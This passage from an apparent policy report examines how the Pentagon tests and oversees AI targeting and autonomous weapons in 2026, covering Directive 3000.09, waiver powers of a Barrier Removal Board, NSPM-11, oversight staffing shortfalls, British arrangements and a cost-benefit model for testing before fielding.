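CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would better match how Maven works, because a mistake early in the chain can determine what the weapon hits. It would also bring frequent software updates under the directive, so officials would need a clear rule for which updates require a new review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update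 of the definitions.

Outsiders can't tell how often the senior review has stopped or changed a weapon. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had needed a senior review. After the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

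### Has the directive changed in 2026?

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive by September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. By law, the defense secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons for it.

Some members of Congress worried about the rewrite from the start. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel then approved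 rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would put some of the directive's test rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with such weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. A law would be much harder to waive than a directive, but rules for fully autonomous weapons would not cover software like Maven.

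Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the nine-country experiment on automation bias, led the Pentagon's work on the 2023 revision. He told NOTUS that possible changes were less of a concern because the military could be trusted to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, but the Patriot record suggests that this interest is not always enough. Testers had found the misclassification problem before the war, and the Army fielded the system without fully fixing it.

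### The January strategy and the Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth's strategy of January 9, 2026 lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding, alongside contracting and hiring. It gives a monthly Barrier Removal Board the authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", meaning those set by Pentagon policy rather than by an act of Congress. Hegseth said in a speech that the Pentagon now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

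The table shows roughly how far the board's power might reach.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test before full production of a major weapon | Law | Congress, by changing the law |
| Senior review of a new autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need |
| Other Pentagon test procedures | Department policy | The Barrier Removal Board |
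| Methods in the 2025 AI testing guidebook | Advice | A programme office can choose other methods |

Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so the board might claim the power to waive parts of it too. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would then have to notify Congress. The strategy does not require the board to consult DOT&E before granting waivers or to publish them.

The board answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also receives monthly progress reports on the seven pace-setting projects, including Agent Network. Hegseth ordered measures of how fast these projects deploy their systems, how much people use AI, and how it affects missions. The last two are to be the main basis for future funding. He did not specify a measure of errors, although evaluators could include one under mission impact. Project leaders therefore have more obvious reasons to seek a waiver than to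 ask for another month of tests.

Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. The text of this 30-day rule contains no order for a commander to use an untested model to choose targets, so the rule is narrower than some accounts suggest.

Thirty days is enough time to rerun recorded cases and compare the new model's answers with the old one's. Tests with operators are harder to fit in, because a crew that sees one planted error a day would need 29 days to see 29 of them. More crews could work at the same time, but they would also need time to learn the new model's weaknesses.

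On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose frontier models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 a year. If a full evaluation also took three months, testers would have eight under way at any time, and each company would have replaced its model by the time they finished evaluating it. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

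Even critics of the strategy disagree about it. Kane and Chaudhry think that removing many of the old barriers was necessary and overdue. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a law article, is harsher and argues that the memorandum turns oversight into "a negotiable exception". The article also objects that the new contract language, which allows "any lawful use" of a company's AI, leaves the government to manage risks that a vendor might otherwise have limited. The strategy does at least make responsibility clearer, because a Pentagon that insists on deciding how to use a model will find it harder to blame the developer afterwards.

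### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, puts more emphasis on testing. In it, Trump ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods. Agencies need to publish these only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

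The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The ship's recommender would not qualify, because it goes blank outside its mission envelope. Taken literally, the definition would require testers to show that a system works in conditions it was not designed for. In practice, they could probably show only that it fails safely in some of those conditions.

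Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump identified neither an office to provide this assurance nor money to pay for it. The memorandum assigns officials to write test methods and a strategy for managing AI risks, and it plans an AI test range if Congress provides the funds. But it doesn't say who decides whether a system has passed. Kane and Chaudhry also say that NSPM-11 sets a one-month deadline for deploying new models, but its published text contains no such deadline. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy.

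Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties. That passage does not specify who is accountable for a wrong strike that results from inadequate testing.

### Three of ten posts

The Pentagon also has an office for responsible AI, which helps programmes manage AI risks. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, according to a GAO report of October 14 described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the staff had been busy with other work, such as guidance for generative AI.

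The vacancies have left the Pentagon with few people to turn its general promises into procedures. They don't prove that any particular system went untested, because the office doesn't approve individual weapons. The office is also part of the organisation that runs Maven and leads Agent Network. In 1983 Congress separated operational testers from weapon developers because it distrusted a similar arrangement. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

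The Pentagon may soon add another organisation with an interest in fast approval. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems, due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Officials want to talk to Congress by the end of December about giving it powers to buy equipment. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the memo states, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A command that buys and uses its own systems could not independently judge whether they are ready unless someone outside it controlled the tests.

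### How Britain divides the decision

According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. These phrases are as open to interpretation as the American directive, and none specifies an error rate or a minimum time for checking a target for testers to use.

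The British arrangements are more specific about who oversees the work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the role of the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers, which includes risk management and the assurance of complex AI. These officers work inside the ministry, so they are less independent than DOT&E.

Britain also has a military regulator for aircraft, created in 2010 after the official review of the Nimrod fire. It is separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft and can restrict unsafe flying, whereas DOT&E can only report what it finds. But the British regulator deals mainly with accidents, so a targeting program that accurately directs a missile to the wrong building might not come under its authority.

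### Field early or test first?

The case for fielding early is strongest when people are already dying for lack of a defence. In 2007 the Pentagon rushed thousands of heavily armoured MRAP trucks to Iraq before it had finished testing them. They protected troops from roadside bombs far better than the vehicles they replaced. They were also too heavy for much of Afghanistan's terrain, so the Pentagon later bought a lighter model. Many more people would probably have died if the Pentagon had waited for a truck that worked everywhere.

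Officials now make a similar argument about drones. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that bureaucracy must keep up with a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Another memo is meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An enemy may change its drones several times during a long test programme, and combat then reveals faults that testers did not think to look for.

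Supporters of testing before use reply that users often can't see when AI has failed. A driver knows at once that a truck is stuck, but someone looking at a direct hit on a screen may not be able to tell that the building was a school, as in Minab. Early use reveals such faults only if someone investigates each result and tells the developers what went wrong. Independent testers can also look for problems that a programme office has little reason to disclose. Kane and Chaudhry add that soldiers will learn to distrust, and then bypass, a model if nobody has identified its weaknesses.

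Their last argument is plausible, but the Patriot crews had the opposite problem and trusted a flawed system too much. An inadequately tested tool could cause both harms, first when soldiers rely on it too readily and later when they ignore it after a visible failure.

A simple calculation shows which facts matter. Let p be the chance that a system has a hidden fatal flaw, q the chance that another month of testing would find the flaw if it exists, and H the number of people it would kill. Let b be the number of lives the system would save if the force fielded it a month sooner. If only lives count, and testers can fix whatever they find, another month of testing is worthwhile when:

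p × q × H > b

Suppose a missile-defence recommender would save three lives a month, but has a 5% chance of a flaw that would make a crew shoot down an airliner with 290 people aboard. If each month of testing has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, the first month saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 290, or about 7.3, lives on average. That is more than the three lost by waiting, so the navy should wait. If testers find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2.6%, and a second month saves 3.7 lives. If they find nothing again, it falls to 1.3%, and a third month would save only 1.9 lives, so the navy should field the system after two months.

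A critic who thought the chance of a flaw was 20% would test for four months. So a fourfold disagreement about the danger would change the length of testing by only two months. The quality of the test can matter more. If a month of testing had only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, even the first month would save 1.5 lives, too few to justify the delay. The 5% chance of killing 290 people would remain, so the navy would do better to improve the test than to repeat it.

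For software that picks fixed targets before a war, b is close to zero, and testing is worthwhile as long as it has a reasonable chance of finding a fatal flaw. Supporters of early fielding tend to think of missile attacks and drones, while critics more often cite wrong strikes on buildings, and both can be right about their own examples.

The two sides also disagree about what opponents are doing. The White House asserts in NSPM-11 that competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but offers no evidence in the published text. Even if that is true, an opponent may gain little from fielding unreliable software quickly. The argument from competition depends on how well the opponent's systems work, and outsiders know even less about how well those systems work than they do about American ones.

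A force that has to field a system early can still limit the risk by giving each waiver an expiry date, listing the remaining tests and naming the official responsible for completing them. NSPM-11 already has similar rules for companies that repeatedly violate its policies. An agency head who wants to keep working with such a company can grant an exception for no more than a year and must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The January strategy sets no such limits for waivers of test requirements.
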